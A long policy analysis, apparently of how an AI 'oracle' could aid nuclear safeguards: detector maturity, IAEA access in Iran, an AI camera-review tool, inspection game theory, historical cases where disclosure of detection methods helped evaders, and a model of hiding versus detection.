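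The experts disagreed about whether anyone needs antineutrino detectors to find hidden reactors, since satellites can reveal a site long before its reactor starts, but they agreed that the detectors would be impractical. A one-tonne detector 100 m from a 100 MW reactor would take a day to collect a handful of events with no background, and about a month with a realistic background. Nobody could keep a truck carrying the detector that close for a month without the host country's permission. A detector across the border would need a huge underground cavern, and the suspected country could see it being built and put its reactor elsewhere.

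In a few cases the experts did lack a method. Utilities store old spent fuel in large sealed casks, and inspectors rely on seals and cameras to show that the contents have not changed. If that record is interrupted, no suitable instrument can check the cask from outside, because the outer fuel absorbs most of the neutrons and gamma rays from the middle. One simulation found that a 20-tonne detector within 50 m of a storage site could reveal the removal of one cask's fuel within a year, but the simulation left out background signals, which would probably be very large. Reactors with liquid fuel pose a similar problem. Better ideas would be welcome in both cases.

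The interviews are imperfect evidence, because the group chose most of the experts through earlier contacts and people who run a system may underrate what it misses. But many of the group's members had spent their careers on neutrinos and had reason to hope the experts would be more enthusiastic, which makes their negative findings more credible.

### What has changed since 2021

In 2021 Akindele and colleagues wrote that no detector had registered antineutrinos from spent fuel and that nobody had observed coherent scattering at a reactor. Physicists have since detected spent-fuel antineutrinos at Chooz and observed coherent scattering at Leibstadt. The Mobile Antineutrino Demonstrator, now in development, is the kind of instrument Akindele's group recommended.

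Users' requirements for relying on a new instrument have changed less. Engineers rate a technology's maturity on nine readiness levels, and safeguards staff typically expect level 7 or 8, meaning a full-size prototype that has worked in realistic conditions and may have passed formal qualification tests. The newest plastic prototype has not yet run beside a reactor. Even a perfect design from an oracle would have to go through the same levels, because inspectors also learn from the tests how to run the instrument and interpret its data.

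Designers of new reactors can accept less mature technology because they have no existing equipment to replace. Maturity level 4, roughly a working laboratory version, is enough for a review of the concept, and level 6 for the later design reviews. An oracle's holders therefore have a reason to ask early about instruments for molten-salt and other unusual reactors. The IAEA is interested too, and its *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026) lists safeguards for mobile, small and fusion plants first among its topics on innovation.

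A new detector has to be ready before talks begin if a future nuclear deal is to rely on it. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and of the American-Russian agreement on disposing of plutonium, relied on established IAEA techniques because they knew how well these worked. A new detector would need a record of few false alarms, since a false accusation could destroy a treaty. To be 95 per cent sure that it raised a false alarm less than once in ten years on average, the parties would need about 30 years of combined operation even if it never raised one, for example ten copies running for three years each.

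### Sampling and the board's permission

Some methods already work, but inspectors lack permission to use them. Environmental sampling detects the tiny particles that nuclear work sheds. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths, seal the cloths in bags and send them to specialised laboratories, where technicians can pick out single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure the mix of isotopes in each. In January 2023, samples from Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 per cent. Iran attributed the particles to unintended fluctuations.

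Inspectors take environmental samples at declared sites, and the Additional Protocol lets them do so at other places they have a reason to visit. It also provides for wide-area environmental sampling, in which the IAEA would collect air, water, soil or vegetation at many points across a region to look for undeclared nuclear work. The IAEA may not ask a state for this until its 35-country Board of Governors has approved the method and procedures and the agency has consulted the state. The board has not given that approval in the nearly thirty years since it adopted the protocol.

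The cost would be a problem even with approval. A country of one million square kilometres with a sampling station every 50 km would have 400 stations, and weekly sampling at each would produce 20,800 samples a year. In 2025 the IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples worldwide, according to figures Xinhua reported from the safeguards symposium. An oracle could reduce the number of samples needed by working out where wind and weather would carry particles, and it could design faster laboratory analysis. It might make the method cheap enough to interest the board, but the governments on the board would still have to agree to let the IAEA sample their own territory in the same way.

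More than 140 states have brought the Additional Protocol into force. However, Brazil, which enriches uranium, has long declined to sign it, and Iran signed in 2003 but never ratified it. Wide-area sampling would therefore be unavailable in some of the countries where outsiders would most like to use it.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, the United States joined in on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran.

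The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes how inspectors regained some access. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, but inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the end of August. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for all declared sites. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's stockpile. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except a power plant in early construction, but Iran had not let them into any of the damaged ones.

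The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the inspections stopped. Since then inspectors have returned only to Bushehr. They were there in early June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), and again in mid-September, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

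Inspectors should check Iran's most sensitive nuclear material every month, but as of early December 2026 they had not done so for almost eighteen months. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of this material, uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, when the bombing began. At that enrichment it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

Remote instruments have kept working throughout. In satellite pictures, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of this uranium, and activity at the bombed enrichment plants. It reported that it could not confirm the purpose of the activity at the plants without going there. It also has not found the plant it was due to inspect on the day the war began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes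 the agency's November finding that it does not know the plant's "exact location", its status or whether it contains nuclear material. Sharper pictures would show the trucks in more detail but not what was inside the containers.

Neither Iran nor the Western powers blame detection equipment for the lack of normal inspections. Iran says it cannot resume them under the threat of further attacks. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that there is "no current technical reason" why inspectors cannot return.

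Iran is an extreme case, because two bombing campaigns gave it an argument for restricting inspectors that few other governments could make. But inspectors' access had shrunk years earlier. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had been following without ratifying. It also stopped reporting new plants at the planning stage, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA has therefore been unable to say how many centrifuges Iran has. A better counting method from an oracle could not have solved this, because inspectors were not allowed into the workshops.

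### Money and workload

Most governments do admit inspectors, and the main limits there are money and time. The IAEA's regular budget provides a little more than €150 million a year for safeguards. That is about €115,000 for each of more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and it has to cover salaries, travel, laboratories and equipment. Analysts also had to study more than 2,800 satellite images that the IAEA bought in 2025.

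The workload will probably grow. The symposium programme has a topic on managing surges in verification as more countries take an interest in nuclear power. Any instrument that only adds information would increase the workload further. Several experts told Akindele and colleagues that the IAEA concentrates on its existing tasks and does not make new technology a priority unless there is a strong need. A new method also brings training costs, and changing the basic approach to monitoring might require amendments to agreements with individual states. The interviewees thought that an antineutrino detector could pay for itself only if it replaced existing equipment and saved enough inspection visits.

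### Software that watches the cameras

The best counterexample to the practitioners' pessimism is a program that saves inspectors time. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, checks the bloc's nuclear sites alongside the IAEA. Its inspectors in Luxembourg review thousands of hours of video to confirm that nuclear material was moved only as declared. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an AI tool that cut the events needing close review from 700 in six months to 11. If each event took two minutes, that would reduce about 23 hours of work to 22 minutes.

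Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, explain how inspectors train it. No ready-made model recognises the casks and cranes of a nuclear plant, each plant looks different, and labelling thousands of pictures by hand takes too long. The tool therefore uses a separate model for each camera and each area of interest:

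1. A large vision model, already trained on other pictures, converts each image into a list of numbers that describes what is in it.
2. A much smaller program, a classifier, learns from the inspector's examples to sort those lists into two groups, relevant and irrelevant. It has little to learn, so it needs few examples.
3. The software picks the images that would teach the classifier most and asks the inspector to label them, a technique called active learning.
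4. It copies each label to similar images, so one decision by the inspector can cover many frames.

Cipiti and Shoman predicted in 2021 that machine learning would suit image review better than material accounting. The tool also avoided most of the obstacles that antineutrino detectors face. The cameras were already in place, so no government had to accept a new device. The work stays inside the inspectorate's secure systems and follows the existing procedure. Inspectors make the final decision, and they took part in the training and the long validation, so the people who had to trust the tool knew how it behaved. Staff from Euratom and the IAEA co-wrote the paper, which should make it easier for the IAEA to adopt the method for its own cameras.

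The 98 per cent figure comes from the tool's developers and measures saved effort, not how often the tool would miss a real diversion. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still catches everything that matters, but real diversions are so rare that inspectors have to test it on ordinary movements of material. To be 95 per cent sure that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of relevant events, they would need to test it on about 300 such events with no misses. If all 11 events in the example were relevant, one site would take about 14 years to supply that many. Thirty sites could do it in six months, but each camera has its own model, so success at one site is only weak evidence of success at the next. Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by also watching a random sample of the events the software rejected.

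Faster review makes a diversion harder to hide only if inspectors use the time they save. They might watch more cameras or look at the footage weeks earlier. Earlier review would help most with plutonium, where the one-month detection goal is already too slow.

### Which answers would arrive soonest

These cases suggest a rough order in which inspectors would adopt an oracle's answers, starting with software for existing equipment. It could sort satellite images, compare a state's declarations with trade records, or find faults in a plant's measurements. The inspectorate can test it on old data and switch it off if it fails, and the inspected state may not notice any difference. Euratom's inspectors still spent a long time validating the video tool, and software whose reasoning nobody understands would probably take longer.

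Even with a finished design, new instruments would take years to reach inspectors, because engineers have to build and test them, inspectors have to learn to use them, and each plant has to find room for them. At the opening of the November 2026 symposium, Massimo Aparo, the head of IAEA safeguards, listed the progress since the previous one in 2022. According to Xinhua, he listed closer work with industry on plant design, a completed training programme for states and the continued development of inspectors' equipment. An oracle could speed this up by designing instruments to a set price. An instrument that cost $100,000 to buy and run for five years would fit the budget that Akindele and colleagues described, but a more sensitive one at $5 million would not.

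Detection methods that require new rights of access would reach inspectors last, if at all. Wide-area sampling has been awaiting a vote since 1997, and governments can also withdraw access, as Iran has. An oracle could help a little by designing instruments that governments find easier to accept. The experts valued antineutrino detectors mainly because they can stand outside a building, with no connection to the plant, and reveal little else about it. A wary government will want the detector farther away, where the signal is much weaker, so better rejection of background would let negotiators agree to a greater distance.

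## Whether knowledge of detection teaches evasion

Inspectors may wait years before they can use a new detection method, but a government may need only a description of the method to evade it. How much the description helps depends on what it contains and on whether the operator of a hidden plant can reduce or disguise the signal.

### Signal, threshold and placement

A state that hides nuclear work can use three kinds of knowledge about detection. It can learn that a signal exists, how strong the signal must be for inspectors to notice it (the threshold), and where and when the sensors operate (the placement).

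A government can be caught because it doesn't know what inspectors can detect. When inspectors took samples in North Korea in 1992, the government apparently did not foresee how much laboratories could learn from them, and the results contradicted its account of a single plutonium campaign. A detailed publication beforehand might have spoiled that surprise. But such a surprise works only once, because every other government learns about the signal from the accusation.

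An oracle asked to design a detector would have to reveal the signal the detector measures, and it would almost always reveal the threshold too. Engineers need performance figures, and a competent physicist could calculate them from the design anyway. The design would not reveal where the detectors are placed, which inspectors choose later and can change. The oracle's holders would learn that only if they asked, for example by requesting the best positions for fifty sensors. A list of weak points in the present system would be more dangerous than either answer, because it would combine thresholds and placements for every method in use.

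### Inspection plans that can be public

Some inspection methods work just as well when the evader knows them. The evidence comes from inspection games, a branch of game theory in which an inspectorate with limited resources faces an operator who may break the rules as cleverly as possible. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) trace many of these models to practical problems, including the IAEA's, and quote a description of the purpose of safeguards as deterrence "by the risk of early detection".

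Suppose a store holds 100 sealed cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. The operator has replaced the contents of eight, which together held one significant quantity. Inspectors have time to open 25 and draw them at random. The 75 unopened cans have to include all eight falsified ones if the operator is to escape. The chance is 75/100 for one falsified can, 74/99 for the next, and so on:

chance of escape = (75/100) × (74/99) × … × (68/93) ≈ 0.09

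The inspectors therefore have about a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified can. Knowing the number of cans, the sample size and the formula doesn't help the operator, because every choice of eight cans to falsify is equally likely to escape detection. The random draw works like the secret key of a good cipher, which stays secure even when everyone knows the method.

Falsifying two cans a year for four years would not improve an operator's chances, because the dummies stay in the store and inspectors draw a new sample every year. The chances of escaping detection in each year are 56, 31, 17 and 9 per cent, so the chance of escaping all four inspections is about 0.3 per cent.

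Random timing offers similar protection. Suppose inspectors check everything at the end of each year and can make one unannounced visit in between. Either inspection would reveal any diversion already under way. If the visit is always at mid-year, an operator can start just afterwards and go undetected for six months. Choosing the date uniformly at random is no better, because an operator who starts on 1 January has six months on average. Under the best plan, a visit becomes steadily more likely until about seven and a half months into the year, and none happens after that. The expected time to detection is then at most 12/*e*, or about 4.4 months, whenever the operator starts. Avenhaus and Krieger devote a chapter to this game and its extensions.

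Publishing the plan does not change the 4.4-month average. If the date leaked before the year began, the operator could choose the better time to start, and the average would rise to 8.1 months. Inspectors can therefore publish the method but have to keep the drawn date secret.

Announcing the inspection plan can help the inspectors. If inspections are expensive and a state never cheats, the inspectorate has a reason to stop inspecting, which would give the state a reason to cheat. When both sides choose at the same time, the usual result is therefore some cheating. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how an inspector can instead move first by announcing a strategy and committing to it. The state then knows the probability *p* that it will be caught. If it gains *G* by cheating undetected and loses *L* if caught, it has reason to cheat only if (1 − *p*)*G*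 is greater than *pL*. When *p* is 91 per cent, *G* would have to be more than ten times *L*.

These results depend on conditions that inspectors cannot always meet. For example, the mathematician Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, warned in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) that a violator may tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their sample. Inspectors can choose at random only from what is on their list, which leaves out undeclared facilities.

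The chance of detection also depends on the instrument. If it misses a falsified can half the time, the chance in the example falls from 91 to 66 per cent. An operator who knows the threshold might be able to prepare a substitute that the instrument often misses, and random selection gives no protection against that. Inspectors can plan for this by assuming that the operator will falsify its data as effectively as possible. Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981) made that assumption for a large reprocessing plant in *The Role of Materials Accounting in Integrated Safeguards Systems for Reprocessing Plants*, and still calculated a 94 per cent chance of detecting a sudden loss of 8 kg in the separation area, against 97 per cent with verified data.

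Ward and Schneider (2016), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, apply the same caution to an enrichment plant. They simulate a list of possible violations and a list of IAEA measures, and calculate the probability that each measure would detect each violation. A game-theoretic program then finds the best use of a limited inspection budget. An oracle could do this for thousands of plants. The resulting plan would be safe to publish if the program had considered every violation available to the state, but publishing the list of violations would be much less safe.

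### A signal the operator cannot suppress

Antineutrinos are the best physical argument that disclosing a detection method need not help evaders. Sandia National Laboratories' *WATCHMAN Analysis* (2014), a set of slides on large detectors of the WATCHMAN type, describes the antineutrino signal as "effectively impossible to falsify, disguise, or shield". A state gains little from knowing that its reactor emits antineutrinos, because it could stop the emission only by stopping the fissions, which would also stop plutonium production.

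A published detection threshold also shows which reactors are too small or too distant to notice. The Sandia analysts calculated how far away a detector could find a reactor producing 10 MW of heat within the time the reactor needs to make one significant quantity of plutonium, plus 90 days. A million-tonne detector could do so at 82 to 125 km if no other reactors were running nearby. With the strongest background they considered, its range fell to between 36 and 45 km. Partly for that reason, the analysts rated searches for undeclared reactors as "potentially subject to countermeasures".

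Publishing detection ranges adds little, because any government with a physics department could work them out for itself. An evader who knows the threshold can build a reactor below it, but a smaller reactor makes plutonium more slowly. A 40 MW design makes about 10 kg a year. At the same rate per megawatt, a 10 MW reactor would need more than three years to make 8 kg, and its operators would have to avoid satellites, informers and customs officers all that time.

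Other signals are less closely tied to the forbidden work. An enrichment plant can enrich uranium while emitting very little, and a careful operator can reduce even that. If the detection threshold is published, the operator can aim to stay below it, possibly at modest cost. Material accounting is an intermediate case. An operator who knows the uncertainty in material unaccounted for (MUF) can estimate how large a loss might pass unnoticed, but better measurement makes that amount smaller.

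### Muffled tests, 1958–1963

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to determine whether instruments could detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how they agreed after 30 sessions that a control system was feasible. Their only seismic records of an underground test came from Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion.

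The agreement soon broke down. Later in 1958 the United States set off seven more underground explosions, and its seismologists concluded from the records that small tests were much harder to identify than the experts had thought. That year, at the physicist Edward Teller's suggestion, RAND scientists also worked out a theory that a state could muffle an underground explosion and reduce its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. If they were right, a bomb twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima could go undetected by the planned network.

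When President Eisenhower's advisers had to decide what to tell the Soviet Union, James Killian, his former science adviser, recommended "complete disclosure of the concept and theory", followed by an agreement to run joint experiments, including nuclear ones. He reasoned in *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky* that if the Soviets accepted, both sides would get facts, and that if they refused, the United States would have shown the world its good faith.

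American scientists presented the theory in Geneva at the end of 1959. The head of the Soviet delegation, Yevgeny Fedorov, at first refused to discuss it, and one of his colleagues suggested that the method might even strengthen the signal. Barth reports that no American or Soviet scientist at the talks took the other side's view on any of the main disputes. But the American case was not simply an excuse to avoid a treaty, since Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, argued for the theory alongside Albert Latter, one of its principal authors, who opposed a ban.

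The two sides did not even agree on the detection threshold for ordinary tests. They fitted different formulas for the seismic magnitude *M* of an explosion with a yield of *Y* kilotons:

American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*  Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The two formulas for seismic magnitude agree at about 45 kilotons and diverge below that. For a one-kiloton test they give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. By the American estimate, inspectors would have to distinguish such a test from some 25,000 earthquakes at least as large each year. The Soviet delegation's final estimate was 3,000. The negotiators settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not cover underground tests.

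This case shows that, by asking how a detection system might fail, the side building it can produce the most damaging ideas for evading it. It also shows that an idea for evasion can obstruct an agreement before anyone has used it. It does not show that disclosure helped anyone hide a test. It also cannot show that the theory alone kept underground tests out of the treaty, because the seismic data were already in dispute and the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a ban anyway. The disagreement over formulas suggests that a published threshold can be a poor guide for an evader. A state that trusted the wrong formula would have misjudged how visible its test was, so an evader would have needed a wide safety margin.

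### Iraq before 1991

By several accounts, Iraqi scientists had worked at the IAEA in Vienna, some of them as inspectors, so Iraq knew what routine inspections covered and how often they took place.

It is hard to say how much the inside knowledge helped Iraq. Inspectors went only where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and any diplomat could learn that from published agreements. The case is good evidence that predictable inspection locations help an evader. It offers little evidence about what a state could learn from the design of a better sensor, because inspectors took no instruments to the buildings where Iraq did its secret work.

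Iraq's skill at concealment did not protect it against a source it could not control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that outsiders uncovered the remaining secrets of its weapons programmes only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. The same skill harmed Iraq after it had suspended the programmes, which it did by 1996. In 2002 American intelligence still concluded that they continued. This was almost entirely presumption, because analysts did not expect to find evidence against a government so good at hiding it. A reputation for evasion may leave a state unable to prove its innocence, and Iraq's reputation contributed to a war.

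### India, 1995 and 1998

In December 1995 American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, India's test site in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, the press reported the preparations, and India did not test. On 11 and 13 May 1998 India carried out five nuclear explosions, and American intelligence gave no warning.

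Many commentators think the 1995 evidence taught Indian engineers which activities analysts could recognise from space, and that the engineers used this knowledge to conceal their work in 1998. This is the clearest case in the public record of a disclosure that appears to have helped an evader. It also fits the distinction between kinds of knowledge, since India already knew that satellites existed but could learn from the pictures how much detail analysts saw and which details alarmed them.

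The failure also had other causes. Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed it for the CIA, faulted analysts for assuming that India's new government would think as Washington did, even though its party had campaigned on a promise to make India a nuclear power. India could also have learned when satellites passed overhead without the ambassador's help, because amateur astronomers track them. If the disclosure stopped the 1995 test, it delayed testing by almost two and a half years, although India also had economic reasons to hold back.

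All three cases are famous because something went wrong in public. Historians have no list of states that read about a detection method and gave up, since such a state has little reason to admit that it was tempted. The record therefore shows that evaders can learn from detectors, but not how often they do.

### Why governments withhold what they know

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) find that exposing a violation in nuclear politics can also expose the source, and the American choice in 1995 is an example of this problem. They propose that a properly equipped international organisation can ease it by receiving the secret, checking it, acting on it and keeping it from spreading further. The accusation then comes from the organisation, so the accused state learns less about the original source.

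An intelligence agency that shares information with an inspectorate has to trust foreign officials with its secrets, and an inspectorate that uses intelligence from a few powerful members may seem to work for them. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that such sharing is risky for both but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements.

Secrecy can also protect the rules themselves. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken an international order, because it raises the known rate of cheating and makes each violation look more threatening to the violator's rivals. Governments that understand this publicise selectively. If a much better detector revealed five small violations in a year, publishing all of them could persuade other states that restraint is naive.

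An oracle would worsen the dilemma, since its owner would probably be one government or company. If the owner kept the oracle's detection methods secret, everyone else would have to take the findings on trust, but publishing the methods would tell evaders what to avoid.

### When transparency exposes the inspected state

Evaders have reason to fear better detection, but an honest state may fear it too, because what inspectors learn could help an enemy plan an attack.

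A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model shows how this fear can rule out an agreement that would save money for both sides. In each period a state can secretly try to build a weapon at a cost *k*, with a chance *λ* of success. If the effort fails, monitoring reveals it with probability *τ*. If it succeeds, everyone finds out. A state caught either way loses the value *S* of the agreement, but a successful one gains *G* from the weapon. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, the state keeps its word if

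[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

With invented values of 1 for *S*, 4 for *G*, 0.1 for *k* and 20 per cent for *λ*, monitoring has to reveal at least 63 per cent of failed efforts. If better technology raises *λ* to 25 per cent, the requirement rises to 87 per cent. Suppose that monitoring able to reveal more than 70 per cent would expose so much about the state's defences that the other side would prefer to attack. The better technology then rules out an agreement that was possible before. An oracle's answer could therefore destroy an agreement just by making weapons easier to build, even if inspections did not change.

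There is strong historical evidence that inspection can conflict with a state's security. Britain resisted inspection of its forces between the world wars because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks had fallen. In the 1990s Iraq most often obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office because it had also concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam had good reason to fear the visits, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Washington took his refusals as proof that he had weapons.

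Technology can also resolve the conflict sometimes. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles could go anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. Later in the decade its negotiators offered intrusive inspection of a single production plant, with a sensor at the exit that could tell whether a missile was a banned type and revealed nothing technical about the others. Both governments came to regard the risk as mild, and they signed the treaty in 1987.

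Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that small satellites and AI can improve monitoring without making agreements easier, because states have to weigh what else the information reveals.

### The value of being known to detect

Detection works partly by deterring states that believe they would be caught, and secrecy weakens this effect. A state that believes its chance of being caught is 30 per cent will cheat if it values success as much as it fears exposure. If the true figure is 91 per cent, inspectors will probably catch it, but by then it has begun a weapons programme and other governments must decide how to respond. If it had known the true figure, it would probably not have started. Keeping a detector secret catches more cheats but prevents less cheating, and prevention is worth more when governments might respond to a discovery with a bombing campaign.

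Allison and Herzog include this effect in their model by assuming that states attempt secret programmes at a rate of 5 per cent a year, which can rise to as much as 20 per cent once concealment has a clear advantage over detection. The increase is a plausible guess, not based on any precedent. It still illustrates that a state's decision depends on what it believes about detection, and inspectors can influence that belief only by revealing something.

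Arms control has survived even when everyone understood the detection methods. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without inspections because everyone knew that spies and newspapers would notice a battleship under construction. The United States and the Soviet Union later limited their missile silos once satellites could count them. Both governments knew what the satellites could detect, but silos were still hard to hide.

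To deter a state from cheating, inspectors have to convince it that they would probably catch it, and they can often do this without publishing their detectors' designs. They could search for test objects hidden by outside experts and publish how many they found. The results would show how likely detection is on average without revealing which objects the inspectors missed.

### Which answers would help an evader most

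The answers below are ordered by how much publishing them would help an evader, from least to most. The order assumes the evader is a state with competent engineers.

| Rank | Answer | What an evader would gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random inspection plans and statistical tests | Almost nothing while the draw stays secret |
| 2 | Antineutrino detectors beside declared reactors | A threshold it could already calculate, for a signal it cannot suppress |
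| 3 | More exact instruments for material accounting | The size of the loss that could still pass unnoticed, which would be smaller than before |
| 4 | Very large antineutrino detectors for finding hidden reactors | The reactor sizes and distances beyond their reach |
| 5 | Software that searches satellite images and trade records | The features that raise suspicion, some of which it could change |
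| 6 | Sensors for faint traces of hidden enrichment | A signal it may not have known about, and a standard for reducing it |
| 7 | Sensor positions, visit dates and lists of weak points | A plan it could act on at once |

The first two answers rely on physics and randomness, so their performance barely depends on secrecy. Accounting instruments rank third because they work only where inspectors already have access, and a state that knows their precision still has to get past cameras and seals. Large antineutrino detectors rank lower because a state that saw one under construction could build its reactor elsewhere.

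The order of the fifth and sixth answers is less certain. Inspectors can retrain software in weeks and keep the details of the current version secret, but a sensor's principle stays the same for as long as they use it. Enrichment sensors therefore rank nearer the dangerous end, even though they might have been the most valuable detectors in Iraq. A list of weak points ranks last because an evader can use it without building anything, while inspectors may need years to close the gaps.

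Stored evidence makes some of these answers less risky to publish. Agencies keep old satellite pictures, and laboratories keep old samples. Even if an evader adapts to a new detection method as soon as it learns of it, it cannot change a picture taken five years earlier. Inspectors could therefore apply a new way of analyzing pictures or particles to the archive before publishing the method.

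## Whether a defensive lead would last, and whom it would favour

Hiding a nuclear weapons programme can get easier even if no detection method leaks, because better commercial tools could let a government pursue a bomb with fewer specialists and smaller workshops. Allison and Herzog modelled the race between hiding and finding mathematically. They did not consider an oracle that works on detection first, but their equations are simple enough to run for that case.

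### A score for each side

The model gives each side a unitless score. *P* measures the technology that helps a state build a bomb in secret, and *D* the technology that helps others notice. *P* starts at 20 and *D* at 50, to reflect the common view that detection is well ahead today. From then on, the outcome depends on the gap *P* − *D*.

*P* grows quickly at first and then levels off at a ceiling of 120:

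*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5*e*^(−*gt*))

Here *t* is the time in years and *g* is the growth rate. The ceiling stands for limits that software cannot remove, such as the amount of material a plant can process. Slow growth (*g* = 0.23) gives an early doubling time of about three years, the recent pace of 3D printing. Medium growth (0.33) gives about 25 months, the interval between OpenAI's GPT-4 and its o3 model. Fast growth (1.19) gives seven months, an estimate of the pace of frontier AI in 2025.

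*D* rises in steps, as detection has in the past. On the ordinary path it gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. On the alternative path, which Allison and Herzog call a "moonshot", it gains 12 points in year 1, 10 in year 3 and 10 in year 6, and ends at 82.

The gap determines the chance that inspectors or intelligence services discover a secret programme:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + *e*^(*κ*(*P* − *D*)))

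The first term keeps the chance of detection at 10 per cent or more however far ahead the hiders are. *κ* sets how sharply the chance responds to the gap, and is 0.4 on the ordinary path and 0.6 with the large upgrades. The paper also prints a version with the sign reversed, which would make detection more likely as the hiders pulled ahead, but the published results follow from the version above. With *κ* at 0.4, the chance of detection is 89 per cent when *D* is five points ahead, 55 per cent when the scores are level and 21 per cent when *D* is five points behind.

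In the simplest runs, states begin secret programmes at a constant rate of 0.05 a year. The expected number of undetected attempts is that rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, summed over ten years. It cannot exceed 0.45, because states make an average of 0.5 attempts in ten years and the chance of detection is always at least a tenth.

### What the model predicts

| Growth of the technology that helps hiders | Undetected attempts in ten years, ordinary upgrades | Undetected attempts in ten years, early large upgrades |
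|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Fast | 0.40 | 0.39 |

An expected number of 0.40 corresponds to a 33 per cent chance of at least one undetected programme.

These figures depend almost entirely on when *P* overtakes *D*. With ordinary upgrades, that happens after about 6.3 years of slow growth, 4.4 years of medium growth or 13 months of fast growth. From then on most attempts escape, which adds about 0.045 a year to the total. In the fast case, the first large upgrade delays the crossover by only about four months.

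A second set of runs lets states respond to the technology. When hiding becomes much easier than finding, more governments might try it:

attempts per year = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + *e*^(−0.1(*P* − *D* − 40)))]

The rate stays close to 0.05 while *D* leads, reaches two and a half times that when *P* is 40 points ahead, and approaches four times 0.05 as *P*'s lead grows further. With fast growth, the expected number of undetected attempts rises to 1.44, and large upgrades cut it to 0.90. With medium growth, it rises to 0.36, and large upgrades cut it to 0.13. Allison and Herzog conclude that detectors can contain moderate growth. If growth is very fast, they expect more from export controls, limits on the release of AI models, and security guarantees that give states less reason to want a bomb.

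They also varied the parameters one at a time, and the size of the response mattered most. Raising the maximum rate from two to six times the baseline more than doubled the risk. Raising the ceiling on *P* from 120 to 140 added roughly 15 per cent in the fast cases, and changing *κ* made little difference. According to the main text, lifting the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk when growth is fast. This looks wrong, because by the model's own formula the share of attempts that escape detection would fall only from 90 to 85 per cent, a cut of about 6 per cent.

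### Weak points in the model

Most of the parameters are plausible guesses, as Allison and Herzog acknowledge. The starting scores may be the most doubtful. With *κ* at 0.4, a 30-point lead means that about one secret programme in 180,000 would escape notice today. Allison and Herzog chose *κ* to match the IAEA's aim of a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion, but in their formula a lead of five points already gives that chance. Iraq hid a large programme for years, so the present is probably less safe than the model implies.

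Two estimates support the attempt rate. The first assumes that about ten advanced countries know the whole fuel cycle and that each has a 0.5 per cent chance of making an attempt in a given year, which gives 0.05 attempts a year. The second counts the four secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Excluding the two that began before 1991 leaves two in 34 years, or 0.06 a year. But this count leaves out undetected programmes, which are what the model is meant to estimate.

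A third assumption, that AI speeds up only the hiders, matters more for the oracle proposal. When AI growth rises from slow to fast, *P* doubles in months instead of years, but the size and dates of the detection upgrades stay the same. Yet the paper itself describes AI that searches trade records for illicit purchases and distinguishes earthquakes from nuclear tests. It is reasonable to expect inspectorates to adopt such tools slowly, but the assumption largely determines the result for fast growth.

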